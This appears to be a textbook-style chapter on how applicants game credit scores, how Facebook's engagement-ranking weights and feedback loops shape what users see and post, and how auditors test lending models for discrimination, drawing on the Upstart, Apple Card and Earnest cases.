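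A single shared score makes gaming more tempting. Suppose an applicant can pass the threshold on one score by spending a weekend opening new accounts, or on every score by spending a year paying down debt. The weekend's work convinces only one of five lenders if each uses a different score, but all five if they share one. In an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2020), gaming is likewise most effective when there is only one evaluation to aim at. Hedden and Raghavan reply that even when lenders use different scores, a person who needs a single loan can pick one lender and game its rule. They suggest averaging several scores into one, so that a trick that works on a single score achieves little.

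A better defence against gaming than secrecy is to rely on facts that affect repayment, such as how much of an applicant's income already goes on debt. These facts are harder to fake, and an applicant who permanently improves them becomes a safer borrower. Secrecy would also reduce gaming, but lenders have to give reasons for a refusal, and honest applicants need those reasons.

With such facts, a known rule can reduce the selective-labels problem. Chien and colleagues studied recourse, telling refused applicants what they could change to get approval. People who make the changes receive loans, so a lender that had refused everyone like them can learn whether they repay. In their simulations, recourse worked best when the inputs were real causes of repayment. If a lender does not know which inputs are causes, Chien and colleagues propose combining recourse with some random approvals. The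 lender also has to approve the people who make the changes, even if it refits its model in the meantime.

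## How ranking for engagement changes what people see and do

A publisher that learns what raises a ranking score can change every post it makes, and millions of people may see the results, whereas a loan applicant who learns what raises a credit score can improve only one file. What publishers learn to post depends on the weights the platform chooses for the ranking score.

### How weights choose between posts

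Suppose a given user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 3% and 4%. If a like and a comment both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so the user sees A first. If a comment instead has a weight of 15, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.63, so the user sees B first. B ranks above A whenever a comment counts for more than two and a third likes.

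Post A might be a neighbour's holiday photo and post B a row about parking. The predictions are the same under both sets of weights, and they can be perfectly accurate. A platform can check whether 4% of users comment on B, but it can't learn from past behaviour how many likes a comment should count for, because that depends on what the platform is trying to achieve. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists sixteen objectives that a recommender can serve, of which engagement is one.

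A weight of 15 for comments is realistic. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook gave text comments 15 to 30 points in January 2018, depending on their length.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Those points were part of a large change to Facebook's News Feed. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. Posts from friends and family would rank above those from publishers and businesses. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so the company had foreseen at least this crude way of exploiting the new rule.

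Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Internal documents show a second motive. The Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

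Staff had little more than a month to set the weights. As Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article about the leaked documents, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would then post. The launch version included these values:

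| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Comment of at least about five words | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a five-word insult from a stranger still earned 9 points. The survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The weights hardly reflect that, since a comment earned thirty times as many points as a like, while being strangers only cut the points to about a third.

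The change worked by the company's main measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. In November an internal memo reported that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The memo's author checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. BuzzFeed's chief executive had complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in the matter, since his company had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, but the memo gives his complaint some support.

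Political parties complained too. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team said its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own negative posts, but Facebook heard similar accounts from Taiwan and India, and a rule that counts a comment thirty times as much as a like gives parties a plausible reason to behave this way.

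Facebook changed the formula gradually. One component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In spring 2020 the company removed this component for civic and health posts, after early tests in which reducing it also reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such fixes, proposed extending the change to other topics. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but he was judging a fix to the metric by its effect on the same metric. Stepanov wrote afterwards: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

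Facebook's ranking system first gave the angry emoji 5 points, like the other reactions. Facebook cut this to 1.5 and then, in a revision planned for October 2020, to zero. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. The company could not have known that every proposed change would leave activity unaffected.

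In August 2021 Facebook began testing lower weights for comments and shares on political posts, and it applied them worldwide in July 2022. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company log with later updates, reports that people surveyed during the tests saw less of the content they did not value. In 2023 the company said it was giving more weight to surveys of what users found informative or worth their time.

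The company rejected the Journal's account of its motives. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Clegg, then its head of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some fixes do more harm than good. He did not discuss the ranking weights. A spokesman also told the Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed, but this does not rule out that the weights made them worse.

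### From exposure to clicks to retraining

The weights determine what a user sees, and the user's response becomes training data for later predictions. Suppose a user would click on 20% of football videos and 20% of cooking videos. The platform shows 50 of each and gets 12 clicks on football and 8 on cooking. Chance alone produces a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. The platform then retrains, fills the next hundred places with the topic that has the higher recorded click rate, and repeats the process.

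| Videos shown in total | Football videos | Recorded click rate, football | Cooking videos | Recorded click rate, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 24.0% | 50 | 16% |
| 200 | 150 | 21.3% | 50 | 16% |
| 300 | 250 | 20.8% | 50 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 20.2% | 50 | 16% |

The football estimate falls towards the true 20% but should stay above the 16% estimate for cooking, so the system never recommends cooking again. Similarly, a lender that wrongly refuses all self-employed applicants can't correct its mistake, because it never sees whether they would have repaid. The user still likes cooking as much as football, but their click records look like those of a football fan.

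Platforms usually weaken this loop by mixing in other topics, and the user can always search for a recipe. If the platform reserved 10 of every 100 places for cooking, the recorded rate would rise to 18% after another 500 videos.

### Concentration and narrowing

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes a similar loop, run on communities of 100 simulated users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item, favouring those near the top of the list. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with an ideal one given how much each user would value every item.

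To measure how alike two users were, they divided the number of items that both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two people have each watched ten videos, four of them the same, $J$ is 4/16, or 0.25. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When they retrained in every round, users kept growing more alike, with no matching gain in how much they valued their choices. The users who got the least value were generally those whose behaviour had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

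The same simulations included one recommender that matched item tags to each user's tastes and another that inferred tastes from everybody's past choices. Both made users about equally alike, but the second concentrated choices on fewer items.

Newer work starts from real records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon shopping data to simulate the feedback loop under several algorithms. Each person bought a wider variety of products, but variety across all customers fell and demand concentrated on a few popular products.

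These results sound contradictory, but both can be true. Suppose five readers each buy only one genre, a different one for each reader. If a shop persuades all five to buy the same five bestsellers, one from each genre, each reader buys a wider variety of books, but they all buy the same ones. For shopping, at least, the results go against the popular idea that each user is in a shrinking private bubble. The purchase records are real, but the loop is simulated, so the findings also depend on the researchers' assumptions about how shoppers would respond.

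Records from a live recommender system can show that the range of items people see and choose is narrowing without showing why. A 2014 analysis of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, found that the films recommended to users, and those they engaged with, became less varied over time. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) note that the 2014 researchers asked whether interests might narrow naturally. Jiang's team built a model to investigate when that would happen.

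### Changed preferences

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, recommendations change what people like. A user has an interest level $\mu$ in each item and clicks on it with probability

$$\phi(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}.$$

A click raises the interest level by $\delta$, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by $\delta$. The expected change each time the item appears is therefore

$$\delta\,(2\phi(\mu)-1).$$

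At an interest level of 0, the user clicks half the time and the expected change in interest is zero. At a level of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time. With $\delta=0.01$, interest then grows by about 0.005 per showing, and after roughly 160 showings the user clicks 88% of the time. A user who starts at −1 drifts just as far in the other direction.

The simulated system showed five items at a time. $\delta$ varied between items and was negative for about half of them, meaning that a click reduced interest. Unless the system chose items at random, its recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. This happened faster in systems that were given the user's exact interests than in systems that had to learn them. An offline accuracy test would therefore have favoured the systems that changed the user's interests fastest.

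Adding random recommendations did not reliably help, because it could reveal which items reinforced interest most. A steady supply of new items worked better, since it lets a platform limit how often it shows any one of them.

The paper proves that interest in a constantly repeated item runs to an extreme if, on average, each showing strengthens strong interest and weakens weak interest by at least some minimum amount. It does not test whether people respond this way, and hearing a song many times can make someone like it less. The model helps identify what a platform would need to measure, but it cannot be used to estimate how much feeds change real tastes.

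### Changed posts

The publishers and political parties that complained to Facebook said they had changed what they produced. This affects everyone who follows them, including people who switch to a chronological feed.

Ordinary users may also change what they post. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee argued that ranking removes the downside of weak friendships, because the feed hides posts from people who share few interests with the user. The employee argued that people then collect hundreds of loose acquaintances and become less willing to post anything personal. The argument is plausible but speculative, and colleagues disagreed with it in the comments.

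It is hard to prove that a ranking change altered what people post, because other things change at the same time. On public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, insults and threats rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. Facebook introduced its new ranking during that crisis, so the rise cannot be attributed to either alone. In the US, shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers who found this thought the ranking change was a possible cause but could not be sure, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

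Concentration, narrowing, changed preferences and changed posts can all produce the same click records, so each needs its own evidence. Testing for some of them requires a comparison with a holdout group of users whom the platform randomly keeps on a different rule.

| Effect | Evidence that would show it | What else could look like it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration on popular items | The share of all views that goes to the top items, in separate communities with different rankings | Some items are simply better |
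| Narrowing for one user | The variety of what the same people see over many months, compared with a holdout group | Tastes settle by themselves |
| Changed preferences | Choices and opinions away from the feed, after months on randomly assigned rankings | People click on whatever the feed offers |
| Changed posts | What the same accounts post before and after a change that reaches different places at different times | An election or crisis |

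### What users say they want

A feed that keeps people clicking may not be the one they would choose. CBS News quotes a Facebook researcher who wrote in December 2019 that "many things that generate engagement on our platform leave users divided and depressed."

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with users' stated preferences on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

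The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
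| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average engagement-ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The difference in anger was larger for political tweets, and the differences on the other ratings were smaller. Readers slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets among them less than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Readers reported that the engagement-ranked tweets made them happier, as the researchers had expected, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, which was the opposite of what they had expected.

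These are immediate reactions to single tweets, and they may fade. Experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on political hostility. The Twitter study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to rate tweets they might normally have scrolled past. On the other hand, Twitter's ranking had already influenced which accounts they followed, so the chronological tweets were not a fully independent comparison.

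Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from each person's roughly twenty tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. Its tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and political hostility than those in Twitter's ranking.

The improvement had a drawback, because nearly all of it came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the alternative feed and Twitter's.

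This may be partly because the pool had only twenty tweets. Twitter had chosen about half of them for engagement, which left few polite tweets from opponents to promote. When the researchers broke ties in favour of non-hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side, so this kind of reranking is a possible remedy.

Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence. People may say they want long articles about the budget, perhaps because that sounds respectable, and then skip every one. Those who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. The wording of the questions matters too. Facebook based its 2018 weights partly on a survey of 69,000 people, but it asked them which kinds of interaction they valued, and apparently not what they thought of the posts or comments themselves.

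People are not necessarily more open-minded in their deliberate answers than in their clicks, either. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. For political groups, their own study found the opposite. Clicks also carry information about what people like. The employee who questioned ranking in 2018 conceded that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook switches ranking off.

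A platform can use evidence of both what users do and what they say they want. Meta describes a feed that predicts comments and also uses surveys asking whether a post was "worth your time". Cases where the two conflict are probably the most informative. If a new ranking raises clicks on political posts while users say they want fewer of them, the clicks alone are a poor reason to launch it.

### Why checks before launch miss these effects

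The BuzzFeed post that drew the most notice inside Facebook was a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It got 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. A reviewer checking it against content rules might well have approved it, along with most of what an angry political party posts in a week. Checking posts one at a time doesn't show whether the ranking weights have made such posts more rewarding to write.

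The weights can also push a post's score so high that a penalty for harmful content has little effect. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even when halved. Facebook's internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* proposed slowing down posts that spread quickly or through long chains of reshares, regardless of their content, because fact-checkers and automated filters missed too much in countries at risk of violence.

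A/B tests can measure effects on the whole feed, and Facebook ran three of them on the new metric before launching it. But they are often too short to detect slow effects. For example, if a ranking immediately raised each user's viewing time by 3% but made 1% of the remaining users leave every month, total viewing would be up by about 2.5% after two weeks but down by about 9% after a year.

A small test also gives publishers no reason to change what they post. Suppose a calm post brings a publisher 100 visits under the old ranking and 60 under the new one, while an angry post brings 80 and 140. During a test on 1% of users, the calm post gets 99.6 visits on average and the angry one 80.6, so the publisher still does better with calm posts. After the full launch, the angry post gets more than twice as many visits as the calm one. Publishers would have a reason to switch to angry posts only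 then, so even a year-long test could have missed the switch.

Users also affect one another, which statisticians call interference. An A/B test assumes that a new ranking affects only the people who get it, which is often false on a social network. If the new ranking makes test users write more comments, their friends in the comparison group see those comments and reply. Both groups become more active, so the measured difference is smaller than the ranking's true effect.

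Interference can hide the benefits of a fix in the same way. The *Big Levers* note describes a planned one-month experiment to test three changes, including a limit on long reshare chains, on 3% of users in the chosen countries, with 1% as a comparison group. Suppose such a change halves the chance that a person passes on a reshared post. In a small test, posts still reach the test users at almost the normal rate, because nearly everyone earlier in the chain is on the old rule, so their measured resharing falls by about half. If everyone were on the new rule, the chance would halve at every step, and a post that needs five people in a row to pass it on would get through only 1/32 as often.

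A test can also overstate the effect of a boost when people compete for attention. If a platform boosts half its creators and each gains 20 views at the expense of a creator in the other half, the test shows an advantage of 40 views, even though boosting every creator would produce no gain.

A platform can reduce interference by assigning whole friendship groups or countries to one ranking, so that most people who influence each other have the same ranking. Giving a whole country the new ranking would also give its publishers a reason to respond to it. But the platform then has far fewer units to compare. Facebook has billions of users, while there are only about 200 countries, and their politics differ.

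## Auditing a lending model in use

An audit of a lending model in use examines decisions the lender has made about real applicants. It can reveal problems that arose after launch, such as a gap between groups that opened when a new advertising partner brought in different customers. The lender's staff, a regulator or an outside firm may carry out the audit, and how much they can see varies widely.

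### Choosing the question and collecting the records

Auditors need a more specific question than "Is this model fair?", one that includes the decision, the groups and the period. For example, they could ask whether the lender approved Black applicants for personal loans less often than white applicants in the first quarter, and whether another model would have narrowed the gap.

The auditor also has to decide who counts as an applicant. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. A minimum credit score removes 200 people from group A and 500 from group B before the model runs, and the model approves half of the remaining people in each group. An audit of the model alone would find a 50% approval rate for both groups, but an audit that counts everyone who applied would find rates of 40% for group A and 25% for group B.

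The law firm Relman Colfax audited the online lending platform Upstart. The analysis in its report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), covers only people who met the minimum requirements of at least one of Upstart's partner banks, because the model never assessed anyone else. The firm also checked whether those requirements changed the mix of applicants and found that they made little difference in the first quarter of 2021.

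The auditor needs the inputs, the prediction, the decision and any price offered for every application, including the refused ones, as well as the later payments on loans the lender made. The records also have to show which version of the model was used for each decision. If a lender replaced its model in June, an average for the whole year would mix the results of both versions and wouldn't accurately describe either.

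### Estimating race from surname and address

Outside mortgages, auditors usually have to estimate applicants' race with the surname-and-address method described earlier, which gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. The method assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is not quite true, since white Americans with Norwegian surnames are more common in Minnesota than in Georgia. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces the problem by adding state voter files, which show where each surname occurs.

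One way to use the probabilities is to assign people to a group if their probability passes a cut-off, such as 80%. Some assignments will be wrong. Suppose the lender approves 40% of group B and 60% of group A, and that 80% of the people the auditor assigns to B and 90% of those assigned to A really belong there. If the errors have nothing to do with approval, the measured rates are

$$0.8\times 40\%+0.2\times 60\%=44\%$$

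for group B and

$$0.9\times 60\%+0.1\times 40\%=58\%$$

for group A. The auditor measures a gap of 14 points when the true gap is 20. In general, if shares $a$ and $b$ of the two assigned groups are correct, the measured gap is $a+b-1$ times the true one, here 0.7 times.

These errors can change whether a lender passes. If the true approval rates are 52% and 60%, their ratio is 0.87, and the lender should fail a test that requires at least 0.90. With the same errors, the auditor measures 53.6% and 59.2%, a ratio of 0.91, and the lender passes.

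An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured gap by 0.7 to recover the true one, but only if the errors are unrelated to approval, and often they are not. Suppose the auditor assigns 100 people to group B and 400 to group A, with the same accuracy as before. Group B has 120 real members, of whom 48 got a loan. The auditor has put 40 of the 120 in group A by mistake, perhaps because they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If those 40 are richer than the rest and got 22 of the 48 loans, the measured approval rates are 38% for group B and 59.5% for group A. The measured gap is then 21.5 points, slightly more than the true one, and dividing by 0.7 would raise it to about 31.

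Relman Colfax used a different method that counts a person with a 50% chance of being Black as half a Black applicant and half a white one. This avoids a cut-off but tends to hide gaps between Black and white neighbours. For example, among 100 applicants who each have a 50% chance of being Black, a lender might approve 40% of the 50 who are Black and 60% of the 50 who are white. The auditor would calculate a 50% approval rate for both groups and see no gap.

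In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) derived the mathematical form of both methods' errors. According to the summary in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), proportional counting systematically understates the gap when its errors correlate with the outcome, while a cut-off can overstate or understate it. More data does not help, because neither method converges on the true gap under realistic conditions. *STRATA* (2025) cites work by Greenwald and colleagues on small-business lending, in which such errors biased measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

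McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, propose a correction that, roughly, compares people who live in the same place but have different surnames. If approval rates fall as the surnames become more typical of Black Americans, the method attributes the difference to race. It assumes that among people of the same race, in the same place and with the same recorded characteristics, surname is unrelated to approval.

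For now, an auditor can at least run several methods and publish the range of results. A narrow pass under proportional counting is weak evidence, because that method usually errs in the lender's favour.

### Comparing approvals, prices and defaults

A large enough sample makes almost any difference statistically significant. If a lender approves 60% of 200,000 men and 59.5% of 200,000 women, the gap is more than three standard errors, although the approval-rate ratio is 0.99. Relman Colfax therefore investigated a gap only if it was also large enough to matter in practice, which for approvals meant a ratio below 0.90. The firm argues that this limit, which is stricter than the four-fifths benchmark, suits automated lending because a modeller can test alternatives to a credit model far more easily than an employer can test alternatives to a hiring exam.

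To compare prices, the firm divided the difference between groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation of all the rates, and flagged results above 0.30. Suppose one group pays an average of 22% and another 20.5%, and the standard deviation is 6 points. The result is 0.25, so the gap isn't flagged, though the first group pays about $150 more a year for each $10,000 owed. Prices are also hard to compare because only approved applicants have one. A lender that starts approving riskier members of a group, and charges them more, will appear to treat the group worse.

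Default rates help to show whether a lender holds groups to the same standard, but averages can mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 83% chance of repaying. Half of group A's borrowers have a 99% chance and half an 85% chance, while all of group B's have an 88% chance. Group B defaults more often, 12% against 8%, even though both groups faced the same threshold. An auditor comparing only these averages could wrongly conclude that the lender had been lenient with group B. It is better to compare borrowers close to the threshold, as in Blattner and Nelson's mortgage study, or borrowers with the same predicted risk. If group B's borrowers default less often than the model predicted and group A's do not, the model is overestimating group B's risk.

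### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real gap. A lender that runs one every month for a year, on separate applicants, has a chance of at least one false alarm of

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46.$$

Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Relman Colfax compared approvals and prices for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, women, and people aged 62 or over, which makes ten comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single round would be 40%.

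The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With twelve monthly tests, each p-value then has to be at or below 0.42%, and the chance of any false alarm during the year falls to just under 5%. Holm's version is a little less strict. At the end of the year, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

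Both corrections make real gaps harder to find. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each group every month and approves 60% of one and 54% of the other. An uncorrected monthly test detects this gap about 48% of the time, but a Bonferroni-corrected one detects it only about 17% of the time. A single test on the year's 12,000 applications would almost never miss it, so the annual test is the better main check. The corrected monthly tests are still useful for faults that appear suddenly, because a six-point gap that lasts one month is only half a point over the year, and the annual test would probably miss it.

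The auditor could also treat one bad month as a reason to look closely at the next, since two false alarms in a row would happen in fewer than 3% of years. The auditor has to write down the chosen rule before the results come in, or they will be tempted to pick the correction that gives the convenient answer.

### Finding the cause and rerunning the search

After finding a gap, the auditor looks for the stage that produced it. Upstart's model first predicts the risks of default and early repayment. A pricing program turns these into an interest rate, and Upstart refuses anyone whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. Relman Colfax ran applicants through the stages in turn, with the same loan amount and term for everyone, so that differences in the loans people requested could not cause a gap.

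An auditor who looks for the causes of an approval gap by comparing only applicants with similar credit files can miss unfairness in the model itself. The invented lender from the earlier sections approved 50% of group A and 30% of group B, but it applied one threshold to everyone, so a comparison of applicants with equal predictions shows no gap. That comparison rules out one kind of unfairness, in which staff treat identical applicants differently. But it does not test the predictions themselves, and a better model might have approved more of group B. For this reason, Relman Colfax did not adjust for creditworthiness when it measured Upstart's approval gap.

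The auditor then repeats the search for a less discriminatory alternative, using the newer applicants and repayment records. An alternative that helps one group may slightly hurt another. In an example from Relman Colfax's 2021 report, a new model raises the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The firm would allow this model because 0.98 is still well above 0.90, though a rule against worsening any group's ratio would block it.

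Finally, the auditor reports the gaps, the margins of error and the untested parts of the process. Three published cases illustrate how much the result depends on the auditor's access and powers.

### Upstart and the alternative it refused

Upstart's model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could make loans more expensive for graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as independent monitor. Under their agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the monitor had to look for alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness. Much of the later argument was about how to interpret "maintain".

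The monitor had unusually good access, including to Upstart's data and pricing program. But it used the company's own estimates of applicants' race, and for the first quarter of 2022 it relied on approval gaps that Upstart had calculated. It did not examine marketing or how loans were handled after approval.

The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in every period reported in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). No price gap reached the 0.30 limit. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race or sex, though it could not check the combinations of inputs that the model creates internally. It then found two alternatives to the existing model worth considering. The last two rows of the table assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right.

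| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Models 2 and 4 both raised approvals of Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor thought that Model 4 lost too much accuracy but that a court would probably find Model 2 good enough.

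Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to judge the 4.8 points. Upstart tests a model by training it on most of its loans, measuring the error on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held out. Suppose the existing model's errors on five held-out parts are 100, 120, 90, 110 and 130, and an alternative's are 104, 125, 95, 114 and 136. The alternative is 4.8 points worse on average. The monitor's method compares this difference with the standard error of the existing model's average, which is about 7 points. The alternative passes because its average is within the range that the existing model could plausibly have scored. Upstart instead compares the two models on each part. The alternative fails this test because it is worse by 4 to 6 points every time, which is very unlikely to be chance. In the actual dispute, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points.

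Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate. The monitor replied, with some evidence, that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In a simplified experiment, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. Model 2 was also as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. The monitor acknowledged flaws in the experiment, including that information from the later loans had influenced the choice of inputs.

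The monitor's range is an odd measure of what matters to a business, though, because it depends on the amount of testing. The monitor calculated that the range would shrink to about 5 points with fifteen held-out parts instead of five. With even more parts, the range might exclude Model 2, though Upstart's business would be unchanged. The monitor also argues that a lender cannot plausibly reject a loss of accuracy that it tolerates elsewhere. Upstart has a fair case by that standard, since it typically considers a one-point gain enough to justify the cost of a model update. A monetary limit agreed before the search began would have been easier for both sides to defend.

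Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so nobody had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the two sides never agreed on a standard, but Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It now searches for alternatives whenever a ratio is below 0.90, though it planned to use its newest search method only below 0.80 because of the cost. Upstart said its own approach could reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called lower approval rates for Black applicants an industry-wide challenge rooted in decades of racial inequity.

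Before any testing, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance-exam scores and began grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also made an adjustment so that colleges mainly serving one minority group would count the same, on average, as others. This change addressed the original complaint most directly, but the monitor did not measure whether it helped.

### New York's Apple Card inquiry

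In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including a co-founder of Apple, reported similar experiences. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both wives' limits within days, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

The New York State Department of Financial Services had legal powers that the Upstart monitor lacked. It obtained several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concludes that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and that there was no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The bank could identify the factors behind its decision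 for each person who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared a bank account often had quite different credit files, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

This is convincing evidence against the original accusation, that the bank treated women worse than men with the same finances, but weaker evidence that the model had no avoidable effect on women. The regulator used regression to compare applicants after adjusting for other recorded facts, and its conclusion is about people with equivalent credit. If women have less credit history because lenders used to put the husband's name on the mortgage, the adjustment removes that effect from the comparison. The report gives no approval rates or credit limits by sex, does not list the facts the regulator adjusted for, and describes no search for an alternative model.

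The inquiry did find poor customer service and too little explanation of credit limits. The law requires lenders to explain refusals, but not the credit limits they set. Goldman Sachs dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing against their terms. It and Apple also started a programme that tells some refused applicants how to qualify for the card. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

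### Massachusetts and Earnest

Earnest, a student-loan company, settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million in July 2025. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the state's allegations and the terms of the settlement. Earnest denied the allegations, and because it settled, no court ruled on them.

Investigators examined the models and read internal policies and chat messages. They alleged that until September 2017 Earnest's refinancing model lowered applicants' scores according to the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, the company automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. When staff refused an applicant for a reason that was missing from a drop-down menu, they chose a different reason from the menu. Earnest also allegedly built a later model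 partly to replicate its earlier decisions, including ones that underwriters had made without firm rules. The state publishes no figure for the racial gap.

An auditor who looked only at the model's scores would have missed the green-card rule and the drop-down menu. Accordingly, the settlement requires Earnest to test both its models and its automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest may no longer use the college default rate or school rankings. It must also keep each application's inputs, prediction, decision and price, along with the payment history of any loan, which is nearly everything an auditor would want. After a first review, it must send the state annual reports for three years.

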